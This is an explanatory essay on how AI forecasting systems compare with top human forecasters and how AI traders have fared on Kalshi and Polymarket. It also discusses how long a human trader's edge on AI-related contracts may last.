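Metaculus compares AI systems with its paid professionals, who are among the site's best forecasters. In February 2026 its chief executive, Deger Turan, said that AI models weren't yet better than the professionals. Metaculus (2026) projected that standard models with a standard prompt would be better by mid-2027. Specialised systems do better than standard models. In July Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, estimated that the best specialised systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against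 36 for the professionals. He thought the best AIs and the best people were too close to tell apart.

AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest open to humans and AI, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September. In July, Metaculus users had given a 15% chance that an AI would win. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning system.

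A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. The startup Preseen's system came third in spring and was about 40th partway through the summer. The people who enter also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. This was a stronger claim than Alexander had made in July. AI and the best people do seem roughly equal on yes-or-no questions that settle within months. But nobody seems to have shown that AI beats a team of the best people who discuss and update their forecasts.

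### Do AI traders make money?

Results from AI traders range from heavy losses to an enormous gain.

| Trader | Money | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models on Kalshi | Real, $10,000 each | January–March 2026 | Lost 16% to 31% |
| The same models on Polymarket | Real | February–March 2026 | Lost 1.1% on average |
| Gemini 3 on Kalshi | Real, $200 | 26 days in spring 2026 | Gained 80% |
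| FutureSearch on Kalshi | Real, $100,000 | June to early September 2026 | Gained 6% |
| A Preseen developer on Kalshi | Real, $35 | Seven months | Reached $1.94 million |

The six losing models come from *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each model traded on its own, making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. The models could only accept offers already on the exchange, so they always paid the spread. Weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi positions, and a chatbot with a search tool has no obvious advantage in predicting the weather. One version of Grok was up 15.5% in early February, then lost 9% in one afternoon when several related bets settled against it. The loss on Polymarket was small partly because one of the six models never traded there.

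The Gemini trader used the proper-betting method of Gu and colleagues and ended with $361 after paying $26 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain falls from 80% to 24%, so a few bets produced most of the profit. Gu and colleagues also simulated trades on archived markets for 18 models. The best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 39 cents per dollar bet, but most models lost money. They assumed that trades never moved the price, which would overstate any strategy's returns in small markets.

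FutureSearch's gain of 6% in about three months is a more believable guide to what a well-run system can earn on a larger sum, though that is too short a period to rule out luck. Kalshi's interest alone would have paid about 0.9% over the same period.

The Preseen developer multiplied his money about 55,000 times. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, however they size them. If everyone on a big exchange gambled that aggressively, a few might win that much by luck, but hardly anyone does, so he very likely had an edge. The published accounts don't identify the contracts he traded. Alexander, who spoke to him, reports that the developer doesn't expect to repeat this result, because his AI has already made the easiest profits and people with similar systems are competing for the rest.

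### What is known about AI contracts

No published test seems to give a separate score for questions about AI. Alur and colleagues included some AI contracts among the 322 they used, but reported only overall figures. Zhang and colleagues let their models trade Kalshi's best-model contracts, but weather contracts far outweighed the rest.

The closest evidence is a FutureSearch run from 26 February 2026, which compared its forecasts with Kalshi's prices. Two of the four largest disagreements were about which companies would have a top-ranked AI model at any time that year. The system gave xAI a 78% chance when the price was 50 cents, and OpenAI an 85% chance when the price was 59 cents.

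The xAI forecast shows how such a system can go wrong. It was the median of three runs, which gave 62%, 78% and 82%. The written reasoning for the middle run put a 60% chance on xAI having already met the condition in January, depending on how Kalshi's rules treated an earlier ranking. Its other figures then imply a chance of only 45% if January didn't count:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.78

So the whole disagreement with the market came from doubt about a past event. The price was strong evidence that the contract's condition had not yet been met, since otherwise it should have traded near $1. A person could also have checked the January ranking against the rules. Neither xAI nor OpenAI led at the end of any month from January to October 2026, so both forecasts now look too high. However, a brief mid-month lead might have been enough for the contract to pay out.

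Old training data is a bigger handicap on AI questions than on most others. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model whose training data ended nine months ago was trained when the record was about 5 hours, while the current record is 27 hours. A search will find the new number, but nobody seems to have measured whether it also corrects the model's estimate of what AI could do next.

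On the other hand, AI contracts suit these systems because much of the evidence is public and written. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says a language model can do in half an hour what would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Finding a benchmark's error rate or the number of attempts behind a headline score should be easier. AI systems still fail to read some web pages, especially those that rely on JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. A leaderboard that changes when the reader switches off style control could be one of them, but developers can fix that problem.

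Cheap research also shrinks the advantage of people who already do the reading for work. At 60 cents a forecast, checking 50 AI contracts every week costs $1,560 a year, compared with the $52,000 estimated earlier for a specialist's time. Anyone with a forecasting system now has a reason to trade on small pricing errors that once interested only practitioners, even in a market where only a few thousand dollars change hands.

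### What a person can still add

Human experts have the clearest advantage over AI forecasting systems when their evidence isn't on the internet. An engineer who spends a weekend running a new public model on problems like those in a benchmark has results that no search can find. AI agents can run tests too, but somebody has to think of the right test and pay for it. The engineer's advantage lasts only until others publish similar results, which may take only days for a major new model.

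A person can also profit from mistakes that AI systems share. If many traders use the same few language models and read the same news, their forecasts will tend to agree, and their trades will push the price towards any error they have in common. Alexander asked two rival systems for the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and got 7% and 8.8%. Shared models and sources would produce this kind of agreement, though one example proves little. Systems that follow the market price also can't correct it. Someone who works with language models every day may be unusually good at predicting their mistakes, such as relying on an outdated view of AI progress or misreading a contract's rules. This could become a trader's most useful technical knowledge, but no trading record supports that yet.

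People may keep an advantage for longer on questions that take years to settle. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting startup Mantic, thinks human judgment still helps on such questions, but AI forecasting systems are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Few contracts about AI run that long, and those that do tie up the trader's money.

A trader can test whether their forecasts still add information by recording the price, an AI system's forecast and their own forecast for each contract at the same moment. If a combination of the price and the AI forecast predicts outcomes as well as a combination of all three, the trader has no edge left, even if their forecasts are good. Comparing the trader's record only with the price would not show this, because an AI system might have found the same pricing errors for less than a dollar.

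How long any human edge lasts depends partly on how predictable the world is. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people and 30% that it will level off near them. Levelling off wouldn't help a human trader much, because anyone can run another copy of a forecasting system, and in Kyle's model profits shrink quickly when ten people share an insight. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, expects prediction markets to "soon just be dominated by AI forecasting systems", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. He sells such a system, so he has an interest in saying this, but the low cost of Liang's winning system makes the prediction plausible. An edge that comes only from reading public documents more carefully than other traders may last months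 rather than years.
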